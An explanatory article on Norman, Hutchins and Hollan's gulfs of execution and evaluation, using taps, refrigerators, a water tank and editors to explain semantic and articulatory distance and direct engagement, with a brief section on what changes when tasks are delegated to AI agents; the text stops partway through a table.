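# The Gulfs of Execution and Evaluation: Why Interfaces Feel Direct, and What Changes When Work Is Delegated to Agents

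## What problem were the two gulfs meant to explain?

The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation are concepts from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to make that easier. The gulf of execution is the distance between a person's goals and the actions a system offers for pursuing them. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's state and the person's judgement of whether they have reached their goal. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman of the University of California, San Diego, used the two gulfs to explain why some programs make people feel they are handling their work directly, while others that do the same job make them feel they are working through an intermediary.

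Both gulfs also occur outside computing. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) illustrates the first with a bathtub. A bather cares about the water's flow rate and temperature, but an old-fashioned tub has separate hot and cold taps, and neither controls just one of these. To get hotter water at the same flow rate, the bather has to work out which tap is which and which way each one turns, then turn both at once. The gulf of execution is this translation from "hotter" to two simultaneous hand movements.

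For the gulf of evaluation, Norman's own refrigerator will do. It had two temperature controls, one for the freezer and one for fresh food, and an instruction plate that told the owner to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. By the time the owner can tell whether an adjustment worked, he may no longer remember what he adjusted. (The refrigerator was bad at execution too. The two controls interacted, and Norman suspected that a single thermostat and a single cooling unit sat behind both of them, which nobody could have guessed from the labels.)

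The gulf of execution goes from the person's goals to the system, and the gulf of evaluation goes from the system back to the goals. A designer can therefore narrow one without changing the other, which is roughly how taps developed. By Norman's account, the mixing spout came first. It made the result easier to judge, because bathers could feel the temperature of the combined stream, but they still had two taps to turn. The later single-lever tap made the action easier, because moving the lever in one direction changes the flow and moving it in another changes the temperature.

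### Commands, desktops and spreadsheets

Both problems were severe on the computers of the early 1980s. People usually operated them through a command language, a fixed vocabulary of typed words and symbols with a strict syntax. Someone revising a document in a line editor saw the text one line at a time, typed a command such as UP 6 to reach an earlier line, and typed another to check whether a change had come out right. Every program had its own conventions. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who used half a dozen text editors in a week, complained that the letter K kept a file in one and killed it in another.

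That complaint comes from Shneiderman's August 1983 magazine article *Direct Manipulation*, which also has the best short illustration of the problem. A car is easy to control because the driver turns the wheel and watches the scene change. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine instead typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to find out where the car now is. Many office systems worked at about that level. The first command is a problem of execution and the second a problem of evaluation, though nobody had yet given them those names.

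Other ways of working had begun to reach the market. Xerox announced the Star, a personal computer for office professionals, in April 1981. In *The star user interface*, Smith, Irby and colleagues describe a screen modelled on a physical office, with pictures that reduced how much users had to type and remember. To print a document, the user dragged its icon onto the icon of a printer. *The Xerox Star* (1989), a retrospective by several of the machine's designers, credits the Star with having "changed notions of how interactive systems should be designed". Norman traces a line of influence from the Star to two Apple computers, the Lisa and the Macintosh.

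Icons were only part of the change, since some of the programs that Shneiderman admired most had none. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, displayed rows and columns of figures, and when the user changed one number, every figure that depended on it changed too. Display editors showed a full page of text as it would print, and the effect of each keystroke appeared at once. Shneiderman cites a 1980 dissertation by Teresa Roberts, who found that overall performance times with display editors were about half those with line editors. His examples also included arcade games, whose players learned the basics by watching somebody else for half a minute.

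### Shneiderman's list

Shneiderman's name for what these systems had in common was direct manipulation. An early version of the idea is in an abstract of May 1981, Shneiderman (1981), in *Direct manipulation*, which treats directness as a matter of degree: filling in a form is more direct than typing tags and delimiters, for instance. The definition that Hutchins and colleagues took up dates from the following year, in Shneiderman (1982), in *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*. It has three parts:

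1. The object of interest stays visible the whole time.
2. The user works by physical actions or labelled buttons, without complex syntax.
3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

He claimed six benefits for such systems. Beginners would learn the basics quickly, usually from a demonstration by a more experienced user. Experts would work very fast and could even define new functions. Occasional users would remember how the system worked. Error messages would rarely be needed. Users would see at once whether their actions were bringing them closer to their goals, and they would feel less anxious because they could follow what was happening and undo their actions. The 1983 article repeats all six and adds a seventh, that users would gain confidence and a sense of mastery. It also adds a fourth principle to the definition, that users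 should be able to start with a small set of commands and learn the rest in layers.

These claims rested mostly on enthusiasm. Shneiderman had noticed that a few systems delighted their users while most met grudging acceptance or hostility, so he talked to the delighted users, examined their systems and wrote down the features those systems shared. This is a sensible way to find possible explanations, but it can't show which features caused the delight or whether all of them together are enough to produce it.

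### What the list left out

Hutchins and colleagues quoted the three properties and the six virtues and asked, "Can this really be true?" They saw promise in direct manipulation. In their opening example, a person analyses data by drawing lines on the screen from columns of numbers to the axes of a graph. If the plotted points fall into two clusters, the person circles one and analyses it as a separate data set. But in the literature they found attractive systems, claims about a certain feeling, and lists of properties that such systems seemed to share, with "no account of how particular properties might produce the feeling of directness". They also wanted to explain why the same systems can sometimes be so tedious to use, which a list of virtues does little to explain.

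Shneiderman offered an explanation of direct manipulation in 1983, so "no account" is a little unfair. He divided what a computer user knows into two kinds. Syntactic knowledge covers details such as which key erases a character. These details are arbitrary, so people learn them by rote and forget them unless they use them often. Semantic knowledge covers what the operations are for and how they combine, such as the steps in moving a sentence from one paragraph to another, and it carries over from one editor to the next. In his view, direct manipulation succeeds because people can act in terms of the task and have little syntax to remember. This explains much about how people learn and forget commands, but less about how they read a display and decide whether they got what they wanted. It also doesn't explain why users feel they are working directly on the document.

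Another explanation was familiarity. Smith and colleagues said that the office metaphor made the Star seem familiar and friendly. Johnson and Roberts (1989), in *Direct manipulation*, found a weakness in that kind of reasoning. They discussed a magazine description of the Macintosh that, like Shneiderman, imagined a car driven by typed commands. The magazine said that most people would not bother to learn such a car when so many others had familiar controls. Johnson and Roberts replied that a steering wheel is not familiar to someone learning to drive, yet it is still easier to use than a keyboard would be. They attributed the difference to the directness of the controls, which brings back the question of what directness is.

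Hutchins and colleagues proposed that directness is an impression, "inversely proportional to the amount of cognitive effort" a person spends operating a system and evaluating what it did. They attributed this effort directly to the two gulfs. An interface that helps people bridge both gulfs leaves them with less to work out, so it feels more direct.

The phrase has no units behind it, although it sounds like a formula. The same article calls direct manipulation an "orienting notion" that can't be quantified in itself, and it offers no way to measure what a designer gives up for more directness. It is safest to read the phrase as a comparison. If the same person does the same task with two interfaces, the one that requires less thought in both directions should feel more direct.

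A gulf lies between an interface and what somebody wants to do with it, so the same program can be direct for one task and awkward for another. A checklist that describes only the interface would miss this difference. Designers also deserve only part of the credit for directness and have only partial control over it, because users adapt to the systems they have. Norman says a gulf can be narrowed by the designer, who can bring the system closer to the way people think about the task, or by the user, who can plan and learn to think in the system's terms. Hutchins and colleagues distinguished two kinds of distance, semantic and articulatory, and added a factor separate from effort, direct engagement, which is the feeling of acting on the objects of interest themselves.

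### Where the idea came from and how it spread

The 1985 article appeared in the first volume of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*. A version of it became chapter 5 of *User Centered System Design*, a 1986 book that Norman edited with Stephen Draper. In chapter 3, *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman built the gulfs into a broader theory of action with seven approximate stages. He also described the gap slightly differently, saying that people hold their goals in psychological terms while a system presents its state in physical terms, so somebody has to translate between the two.

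Norman became the best-known exponent of the gulfs, but in a footnote to his chapter he credits Hollan and Hutchins with emphasizing the discrepancy between user and system and suggesting that it is a gulf which user and designer must bridge. He says the idea came up during one of the many revisions of the direct manipulation chapter. So the concept was first used to explain one specific puzzle about graphical interfaces, and then became part of the general theory. Shneiderman, whose list had raised the puzzle, read a draft and is thanked in the article for his comments.

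Most people who know the gulfs probably learned of them from Norman's popular 1988 book, *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, which he later renamed. The Bactra Review's review of the book illustrates both gulfs with a video recorder. The owner can't work out how to make it tape channel 4 at eight on Thursday, and has no warning that it will record channel 5 at nine on Wednesday of the following week.

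The revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) illustrates the gulfs with a filing cabinet whose drawer is stuck. The handle and catch show how to open the drawer, but when that fails, nothing suggests what else to try. Twisting and pulling give no sign of whether the drawer is any closer to opening. In this version, the gulf of execution is where people "try to figure out how it operates", and the gulf of evaluation is where they try to figure out what happened. This is easier to grasp than the original but differs slightly from it. It suggests that a practised user, who has nothing left to figure out, no longer faces a gulf, whereas Hutchins and colleagues insisted that practice makes a gulf easier to cross without making it smaller.

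### Handing the task over

In these examples, people do the work themselves. Johnson and Roberts saw in 1989 that this might change. They wrote that direct manipulation encourages people to think of computer systems as tools, while natural language interfaces encourage people to think of them as "assistants, agents, or coworkers", and they wondered which users would come to prefer.

An agent here is software that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. Delegation means giving it a task. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, stress that people who delegate an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" also leave the agent to decide much of how to do the job. A trace is the record that an agent shows of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use the word for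 the planned steps, the descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, the summaries, the citations and the screenshots. People need this record to find errors so that they can correct them.

Agents of this kind are now consumer products. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots, until then part of a $100-a-month plan, to subscribers who pay $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them into. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

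The buyer in that example gets from goal to action with a single approval, and does not even have to think of the goal. But the buyer has not read the policy or filled in the request, and can judge whether the claim was proper only from the dot's record and the shop's reply. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described a person who acts and then looks at the result. What happens to each gulf when someone else acts and the person only looks at the result?

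## How does a person get from a goal to an action and back to a judgement?

In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman calls the things a person cares about psychological variables, and the things a machine's controls change physical variables. For example, a bather cares about comfort, but the taps control the flow of hot and cold water. Crossing either gulf means converting one kind of variable into the other.

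### The sum behind a hot bath

Some invented numbers show how much work the conversion can involve. Suppose the hot pipe supplies water at 60°C, the cold pipe supplies it at 10°C, and each tap lets through 6 litres a minute. The bather cares about flow and temperature, which depend on the hot flow H and the cold flow C:

flow = H + C

temperature = (60H + 10C) / (H + C)

The tub is therefore filling at 12 litres a minute with water at 35°C. Now the bather wants 40°C at the same flow. Opening only the hot tap, to 9 litres a minute, gives 40°C but raises the flow to 15. Closing only the cold tap, to 4 litres a minute, also gives 40°C but lowers the flow to 10. The water is 40°C whenever the taps run three parts hot to two parts cold, and the only settings in that ratio that add up to 12 litres are 7.2 of hot and 4.8 of cold. To reach them, the bather must open the hot tap and close the cold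 tap by the same amount.

Nobody does this sum in the bath, of course. People turn a tap, feel the water and turn again.

The valve in a single-lever tap makes the conversion unnecessary. The bather leaves the total flow at 12 litres and raises the share of hot water from 50 to 60 per cent. The pipes still carry 7.2 litres of hot water and 4.8 litres of cold, but the bather makes only one movement.

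In 1986 Norman presented this tap as a success, though he noted that first-time users might find it harder to understand because its mechanism is less visible. In the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, he calls the new taps beautiful and unusable. Manufacturers had never agreed on which movement changes the temperature, which changes the flow, or which direction means more of either. The lever controls the right variables, but a guest in an unfamiliar bathroom can't tell which way to push it.

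### Any device with two controls

Norman also put the problem in general terms. A person has two goals, G1 and G2, which give rise to two intentions, I1 and I2. A goal is the state the person wishes to achieve, and an intention is the decision to act so as to achieve it. The device has two control mechanisms, M1 and M2, two physical variables, V1 and V2, and an overall physical state, S. They are related like this:

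V1 = f(M1, M2)

V2 = g(M1, M2)

S = h(V1, V2)

Here f, g and h are whatever relationships the device has. Either control may affect either variable, and the state depends on both variables.

For the two-tap tub, M1 and M2 are the positions of the taps, V1 and V2 are the flows of hot and cold water, and S is the state of the water in the tub. Each tap affects only its own pipe, so f and g are simple. Getting from S to "comfortable" is the hard part. Norman gives no equation for that step and says only that the mapping between the system's state and a person's interpretation of it is complex.

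The single-lever tap makes f and g more complicated, because each movement of the lever changes the flow in both pipes. But it makes the bather's job easier, because each movement changes one thing the bather cares about. What matters to the user is the overall relation between the control and the goal, however complicated the steps between them. This fits Norman's advice that designers concentrate on the mappings between psychological and physical variables. The notation is useful for keeping track of those mappings, but nobody could use it to calculate how wide a gulf is.

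### Seven stages

Norman divided what a person does, from goal to action and back, into seven approximate stages. The goal belongs to neither gulf, because the person starts from it and later returns to it.

| Stage | Gulf | Getting a hotter bath |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Neither | The bather wants a comfortable bath |
| Intention | Execution | The bather decides to make the water hotter without changing the flow |
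| Action specification | Execution | The bather works out which way to turn each tap, and roughly how far |
| Execution | Execution | The bather turns the taps |
| Perception | Evaluation | The bather feels the stream |
| Interpretation | Evaluation | The bather takes the feeling to mean that the water is warmer but slower |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | The bather decides whether this is what was wanted |

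"Execution" and "evaluation" each name both a gulf and one of the stages that cross it. The 2013 book calls those two stages "perform" and "compare", and replaces "intention" with "plan". In action specification, which happens entirely in the head, the person works out what state the system should be in, which control settings would produce that state, and which hand movements would produce those settings.

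Norman chose seven stages for the sake of symmetry, without experimental evidence for that number. In two earlier papers he had used four: intention, action sequence, execution and evaluation. He explains in a footnote that he then separated goals from intentions and added perception and interpretation, so that the stages of evaluation would correspond better to the stages of execution. Perception corresponds to execution, interpretation to action specification, and evaluation to intention. In the same footnote, he denies that there are really "clean, separable stages" at all.

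He thought approximations were good enough. Engineers design bridges with simplified models of stress, and a designer can learn something by treating short-term memory as five slots, even though that model is "clearly wrong in all its details". By this standard, the stages are useful if they help a designer find where people get stuck.

In practice, people also skip stages in the table, repeat them and take them out of order. In the 2013 book, Norman contrasts a skilled driver, who thinks "left" and turns left without consciously specifying the action, with a learner, who has to think separately about brakes, pedestrians, mirrors and signals.

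The cycle can also begin with an event. Someone monitoring a complex process may have nothing to do until an indicator drifts out of range or an alarm sounds. The operator then perceives and interprets the signal and diagnoses the fault before forming a goal. Norman adds that the operator must check both whether the action worked and whether the diagnosis was right, because a correctly performed remedy for the wrong fault is still a failure. Everyday goals can be even less definite. People try a café because they happen to be passing it, which Norman calls opportunistic action. Some critics object more broadly that goals are not fixed before people act.

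### One letter, four intentions

The longest worked example in the chapter concerns a letter. Somebody has typed it on a word-processing system of the period and printed a draft, and it doesn't look right. The file on this system contains the text mixed with formatting codes, and the writer must run a separate formatting step to see the finished page. Norman traces four intentions:

1. Improve the appearance of the letter.
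2. Change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs.
3. Replace the code .pp with the code .sp wherever it occurs in the file.
4. Format the file.

The first intention gives almost no hint of what to do, so the writer has to solve a problem to reach the second. Getting from the second to the third requires knowing the codes. The writer then has to turn the third into a sequence of editor commands, and the commands into keystrokes. Together, these steps take the writer across the gulf of execution.

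The writer needs the fourth intention to evaluate the change. After the replacements the screen still shows codes, so the writer can confirm that .sp has replaced .pp but can't see whether the letter looks any better. To find out, the writer must go through another complete cycle of execution, forming the intention, specifying an action and carrying it out.

When the new page arrives, the writer has to check whether the file formatted properly, whether the right codes changed, whether the paragraphs are now blocks, and whether the letter looks better. The overall goal behind these checks is to convey a message to somebody. The writer therefore has to judge one outcome against intentions at several levels, which Norman calls the problem of level. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Every .pp may be gone and every paragraph may be a block, but the letter may look worse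 than before.

Failure is harder to read than success. If the page looks wrong, the writer may have mistyped a command, chosen the wrong code, or been mistaken in thinking that block paragraphs would help. Each error calls for a different repair. An editor could report that it had made twelve replacements, but that would settle only the third intention. Norman thought that researchers were just beginning to understand this problem and that the usual kinds of display did nothing to help with it. (He uses the same phrase for a separate design question, how specialised a tool should be. An apple-peeler matches one intention very well and is useless for most others.)

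### When the answer comes late

People can get by with poor controls if they see the result quickly. With most taps, for example, a wrong turn is easy to notice and correct. Quick correction isn't possible when the result is delayed. Norman once timed a shower whose water took five seconds to change temperature because it had to travel through a couple of metres of pipe. A person who turns that control the wrong way may well turn it again before feeling the effect of the first turn.

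The refrigerator with the 24-hour delay is a much worse case, and not only because of the delay. Its instruction plate listed a letter and a number for each result, such as D and 7–8 for a colder freezer, or B and 8–9 for the coldest fresh food. In the 2013 book, Norman asks readers how they should adjust the controls if the freezer is too cold and the fresh food is just right. The plate reproduced in the 1986 chapter has no entry for this combination.

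The compartments shared a single thermostat and cooling unit, as Norman suspected and the later book confirms. One control set the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. A person going by the labels would turn only the control marked "freezer", which would be right if each compartment had its own sensor and cooling unit.

As a simplified example, suppose the cooling unit produces 10 units of cold and sends 7 to the freezer and 3 to the fresh food. To cut the freezer's supply to 6 and keep the fresh food's at 3, the owner must reduce the total to 9 and the freezer's share from 70 per cent to about 67. The owner has to make two adjustments together, as with the two-tap bath, but must wait a day to see the result.

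Without the right model, the owner can't make much sense of the result. Suppose somebody turns the freezer control, and a day later the fresh food has warmed up. An owner who thinks the two compartments have separate cooling systems might blame the weather or a door left open, while one who knows they share a system would expect the change. Both perceive the same temperature but differ at the interpretation stage.

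Even with the correct model, Norman could not work out which control set the thermostat, which one divided the air, or which compartment held the sensor. He complained that he should not have to run controlled experiments and keep a laboratory notebook to set the temperature of his refrigerator.

Essence of Software's *Conceptual models* disputes Norman's diagnosis of the refrigerator problem. In 1986 Norman thought the task would be "much easier" if the controls clearly showed what each one did, and in 2013 he still blamed the false model they suggested. *Conceptual models* argues that relabelling the controls "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would correct the model but would not help at all, because the refrigerator would still lack suitable controls.

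The bath suggests that this is mostly right, since a bather whose taps are correctly labelled "hot" and "cold" still has to coordinate them. But "not at all" goes too far, because an owner with the new labels would know which control to try first. Essence of Software also describes Norman as largely taking the mechanism for granted and improving only its presentation. That is a little unfair to the 2013 book, where Norman praises a replacement refrigerator with two independent controls marked in degrees, and sketches a cheaper design in which a computer chip adjusts a valve to keep each compartment at its target temperature.

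A heating thermostat is a clearer example of why models matter, as Essence of Software acknowledges. Many people turn the dial to the top because they think the room will warm faster. But the dial sets only the temperature at which the heating switches off, so the room warms at the same rate. Someone who learns the correct model can use the dial better without any change to the thermostat.

Some evidence also comes from real homes. In a thesis on home heating, Revell studied six householders and found that differences in their mental models explained differences in how they said they used the controls. Misunderstandings about how the controls worked together and what makes a boiler fire explained variations in consumption between households. Six people are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are, but the result suggests that understanding each control separately is not enough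 when the controls affect one another.

### The designer is not in the room

Norman distinguishes three things to explain how users like the refrigerator's owner get the wrong idea. The design model is the designer's conception of the system, and the user's model is the user's conception of it. The user forms that conception from the system image, which consists of the knobs and displays, the manual, the help facilities and the error messages. Norman's 2013 book also includes advertisements, salespeople's explanations and experience with similar products in the system image.

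The designer knows how the refrigerator works but isn't in the kitchen to explain it. The user sees two controls named after two compartments, which suggests the wrong model. The designer can bring the user's model closer to the design model only through the system image, which includes the controls and the documentation, and Norman warns that people do not always read the latter.

Norman compares a conceptual model to scaffolding for building bridges across the gulfs. People need it while they are learning and when something goes wrong, but experts can usually do without it. Steering a small boat by compass, for example, involves only one control, the tiller, but pushing it to the left turns the boat to the right. A novice who consults the compass, works out the direction and only then moves the tiller will find steering very hard. Picturing what the rudder does to the water makes it simple.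 The picture need not be accurate, Norman says, as long as it helps the sailor remember which way to push.

Norman uses VisiCalc, the early spreadsheet, to show how much a good conceptual model can make up for. Accountants and budget planners already thought in rows and columns of figures, so the program matched how they thought about their work. Its commands were cryptic and easy to get wrong, and Norman suggests they could serve as an exercise in how not to choose names. The program succeeded anyway, and he concludes that designers should get the conceptual model right first and treat command names as a secondary issue.

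One successful product can't establish that ranking, and he gives two reasons why VisiCalc succeeded despite its commands. Many of its users ran no other program, so its commands didn't clash with any others, and most used it so often that the commands became automatic. Neither reason would have applied to Shneiderman when he used half a dozen text editors in a week.

### Moving the system or moving the person

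The single-lever tap narrows a gulf by moving the system closer to the user. The sailor who learns what a rudder does and the letter-writer who memorises the formatting codes narrow it by moving closer to the system. Norman puts the main responsibility on the designer. Crossing the gulfs takes mental effort unless the situation is simple or the user is an expert, and neither is true for most people using a complicated system.

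When a designer moves the system closer to the user, help with one stage can hinder another. A menu supports intention and action specification by reminding people what they can do and how to ask for it, but it often slows execution. Extra information on the screen may help people evaluate what has happened but distract them from deciding what to do next. Norman sees the long argument over command languages versus menus and icons as a disagreement about which stage to support. Beginners need to know what is possible, while experienced users know what they want and would like to specify it quickly. Designers can also relieve users of too much work, and Norman warns that overautomation turns people into passive observers.

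Software lets a designer make more thorough changes than plumbing does. Essence of Software points out that the designer of an old thermostat had good reason to keep its cheap mechanical switch and work on how people understood it. In a modern thermostat, features such as schedules and a vacation mode are written in code, so the designer can change them as freely as the screen that presents them. If people keep misunderstanding a feature, the designer can replace it with one that fits what they are trying to do.

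A display editor moves the system in this way for the letter-writer. The writer selects the indented paragraphs and turns them into blocks on a page that already looks like the printed letter. The third intention disappears because there are no codes to replace, and the fourth because there is no separate formatting step. The first two remain, because the writer still has to think of a change that might improve the letter and judge whether it did.

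## What makes an interface feel direct?

With a display editor, a letter-writer has to form only two of Norman's four intentions, and the page on the screen seems to be the letter itself. Hutchins and colleagues trace these effects to different causes. An interface takes less thought to use when there is less distance between what a person has in mind and what the system accepts or displays. Direct engagement makes it feel like handling the real thing. An interface can do well on distance but badly on engagement, or the reverse.

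### Every device has two languages

In this theory, distance always lies between a language and something else. Hutchins and colleagues count anything a person does to instruct a device as an expression in its input language, including flipping a switch or turning a steering wheel. A quarter-turn of the wheel means roughly what LEFT 30 DEGREES meant in Shneiderman's imaginary car. The output language is whatever shows the person what has happened, such as a gauge or a line of text. Hutchins and colleagues note that the two languages often share little vocabulary, and they thought output languages were often impoverished.

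Treating an interface, even a steering wheel, as a language makes it possible to separate meaning from form. For most words the connection between the two is arbitrary. "Dog" and "chien" mean the same thing, and neither looks nor sounds like a dog. Commands are often just as arbitrary, which is how K could keep a file in one of Shneiderman's text editors and kill it in another. An interface can therefore fail by having no good expression for what a person means, or by having one whose form gives no hint of its meaning.

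Semantic distance is the gap between what the user wants to say or know and the meanings that the interface language can express. Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an expression and its physical form. (Hutchins later preferred the name "referential distance", but most writers kept the original.)

### Semantic distance

Hutchins and colleagues define semantic distance by whether users can say what they want to say in the interface's language, and whether they can say it concisely.

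A language can let people say what they want without letting them say it concisely. The computer scientist Alan Perlis warned of the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that only reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, yet it can in principle carry out any computation. Somebody could format a letter on one, but would have to plan every symbol. *Graphical Interfaces for Simulation* (Hollan, Hutchins and colleagues, 1986) describes an interface as semantically direct to the extent that people can say what they want without circumlocution.

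To bridge the gulf of execution, the user or the system must supply each step between an intention and the machine's lowest-level operations. Semantic distance is the part of that work left to the user. The letter-writer had to know the formatting codes, but wouldn't have needed to in an editor with a "block paragraph" command.

For the gulf of evaluation, the authors use an example from Steamer, a program that Hollan and Hutchins helped build for teaching people to run steam propulsion plants. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank, but the gauge shows only the current level. To find the rate, the operator has to take two readings and do a sum:

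rate of rise = (level now − level before) / time between readings

Suppose the operator wants the water to rise at 2 centimetres a minute and reads the gauge every 30 seconds. After the second reading, the operator closes the valve a little, and after the third, a little more. The numbers below are invented.

| Time | Level gauge | What the operator works out | Rate display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 120.0 cm | Nothing yet | 3.0 cm/min |
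| 0:30 | 121.5 cm | 1.5 cm in half a minute is 3.0 cm/min, which is too fast | 3.0 cm/min |
| 1:00 | 122.7 cm | 1.2 cm in half a minute is 2.4 cm/min, still too fast | 2.4 cm/min |
| 1:30 | 123.7 cm | 1.0 cm in half a minute is 2.0 cm/min, as intended | 2.0 cm/min |

The operator can work out the rate from the gauge readings, but only by remembering one reading until the next and then doing the arithmetic. With a rate display, the machine does the arithmetic and the operator only has to compare 3.0 with 2.0.

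The gauge works better for a different goal, such as stopping when the water reaches 150 centimetres, because the operator can read the level directly. With only the rate display, the operator would have to multiply each rate by the time it lasted and add up the results. This gives a rise of 3.7 centimetres over the minute and a half, but the operator would still need to know that the water started at 120 centimetres.

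"Direct Manipulation Interfaces" uses musical instruments to show that directness depends on the task. To play middle C on a piano, a person finds the key and presses it. On a violin, the player has to place a finger in exactly the right spot on the G string and draw the bow across it. The piano is semantically more direct for this task. But playing a piece of music well also takes control over subtler things, such as vibrato, the slight changes of pitch that add expression. A violinist can produce vibrato with a finger on the string. A pianist can't, because a pianist "throws hammers at strings" and never touches them.

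The two questions explain the reversal. A violinist can express a plain middle C, but not concisely, while a pianist cannot express vibrato.

Because directness depends on the task, Hollan and colleagues considered it an "egregious error" to discuss an interface's design apart from the task it supports. They also rejected as naive the idea that high-resolution screens and pointing devices are the key to direct manipulation. Such equipment can support directness but does not guarantee it.

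### Articulatory distance

A few words sound like what they mean. "Boom" imitates an explosion, and a speaker can stretch the word "long" to suggest a long time. Interfaces can use this kind of resemblance more than speech can, because their expressions can be movements, pictures or sounds. For example, moving a mouse mimics the cursor movement it produces.

Nielsen (1992), in *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*, treats directness as a matter of degree and roughly ranks ways of pointing at a place on a screen. Touching the spot is the most direct. Using a mouse is slightly less direct because it moves in a different plane from the screen, and pressing the arrow keys repeatedly is less direct still. The order can change with the task. Nielsen considers a mouse better than a stylus for dragging an icon but worse for handwriting.

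One of Nielsen's own designs had a short articulatory distance in the gulf of evaluation and a long one in the gulf of execution. His hypertext document, a set of linked pages, began with a picture of a book cover. Readers who came back to the picture easily recognised it as the start of the document. But clicking on the cover to open the book worked badly. Nielsen attributed this to the fact that people lift a book's cover, whereas a click pushes a button down.

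Hutchins and colleagues isolate articulatory distance in the gulf of evaluation by comparing a table of numbers with a moving graph of the same variable. Both contain the same information, so they can be equal in semantic directness. In the tank example, the table would list 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0, while the graph would show a line falling towards a mark at 2. The numeral 2.4 is no smaller on the screen than 3.0, so the operator has to read and compare the numbers in the table, but can see the line drop on the graph.

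Semantic and articulatory distance are not always this easy to separate. Suppose the display plots the tank's level over time instead of showing its rate of change. The slope of the line shows how fast the water is rising, so the operator can see the rise slow down without subtracting one reading from another. The plotted levels mean the same thing as the levels on the gauge, so by definition only the articulatory distance has changed. Yet the operator no longer has to do the arithmetic that "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" counts as semantic distance. The paper's Steamer example doesn't separate the two either, because it both introduces a new quantity and shows it graphically. A designer can still usefully ask whether a display shows what the user wants to know and whether it looks like what it means, but one change may improve both.

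Each kind of distance occurs in both gulfs, so there are four distances. Hutchins and colleagues match them to four of Norman's seven stages.

| Gulf | Distance | What the person has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Semantic | Get from the goal to a meaning the system accepts | Intention |
| Execution | Articulatory | Get from that meaning to a physical action | Action specification |
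| Evaluation | Articulatory | Get from the form of the output to its meaning | Interpretation |
| Evaluation | Semantic | Get from that meaning to a judgement about the goal | Evaluation |

Execution and perception are the points of physical contact with the machine, so neither has a distance of its own.

In these terms, the old pair of bath taps has a semantic problem because it offers no single expression for "warmer". The single-lever tap has one, but a guest who can't tell which way to push the lever has an articulatory problem.

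### Direct engagement

Suppose the letter-writer could type "put these paragraphs in block form" and the system always understood. The semantic distance would be very short, but the writer would still feel that somebody else was doing the work. Hutchins and colleagues say such an interface follows a conversation metaphor. The user and the system exchange descriptions of a world the user may not be able to see, so the user works with words about the objects of interest rather than with the objects themselves.

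Hutchins (1987) explains in *Metaphors for Interface Design* that this gives the user extra work. The user must either keep track of the hidden world mentally, and risk trying something its current state doesn't allow, or keep asking for reports, for example by listing the file names before every operation on a file. Hutchins suspects that the metaphor became popular partly because of the teletype, the keyboard and printer that people used with computers for decades. A teletype could exchange only lines of characters, so using one resembled a conversation.

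The alternative is the model-world metaphor, in which the interface is itself a world that changes in response to the user's actions within it. In Steamer, a pump's icon is red when the pump is off and green when it is on, and animation shows the flow through the pipes. Clicking the icon turns the pump on or off, so the same picture shows the pump's state and lets the user change it. Hutchins and colleagues compare the effect to a well-staged play, whose audience willingly forgets that the characters are actors.

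For the illusion to work, the user must be able to use something the system has displayed as part of the next command. "Direct Manipulation Interfaces" uses Stephen Draper's term for this property, inter-referential input and output. Its main example is a list of files. On most systems of the time, the list contained only names, and doing anything to a name on the screen had no effect on the file. To delete a file, the user had to type its name in a new command. In a model world, the list would seem to contain the files themselves. The user could point at one and delete it, and the list would change to match.

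Even a list of words without pictures can have this property, as long as the user can act on each item and the item changes accordingly. Ordinary screen editors already had it, since the characters a person types stay on the screen and can be changed later. Ordinary conversation lacks it, because people can refer to what somebody said earlier but can't alter it.

Chat interfaces have made this distinction relevant again. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who instruct a language model by typing face all the problems identified in the 1980s. They work on sentences instead of the objects of interest, they struggle to put their intentions into words, and the form of those words is a poor match for the action they want. The paper proposes a graphical layer on top of ChatGPT as a remedy. To add a stem to a drawing of a flower, a user types "draw a black line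 from here to there", then drags a petal from the drawing onto the word "here". A small picture of the petal replaces the word. The system's earlier output becomes part of the user's next input, so the user doesn't have to explain which of several identical petals is meant.

On editing tasks, participants were 50 per cent faster and 25 per cent more successful with this system than with ordinary ChatGPT. The system also added undo, a toolbar of reusable commands and highlighting of changes, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from inter-referential input.

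Hutchins and colleagues list four minimum requirements for direct engagement, partly drawn from work by Brenda Laurel:

1. Both execution and evaluation are semantically and articulatorily direct.
2. Input and output are inter-referential.
3. The system responds without delay, except where a delay belongs to the task itself. (A real tank takes time to fill, so a simulated one may too.)
4. The interface is unobtrusive. A user who notices it is no longer dealing only with the objects of interest.

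### A space of interfaces

Hutchins and colleagues combine the two causes of directness in a diagram. One axis runs from interfaces that work like a conversation to those that work like a world, and the other shows distance from the user's goals. The corners represent four types of interface. The last column gives an example of each type for the water tank, using invented commands and controls.

| Type | Metaphor | Distance | How to make the water rise at 2 cm a minute |
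|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level language | Conversation | Long | Type a valve setting, request two level readings, work out the rate and type a new setting |
| High-level language | Conversation | Short | Type FILL AT 2 CM PER MINUTE |
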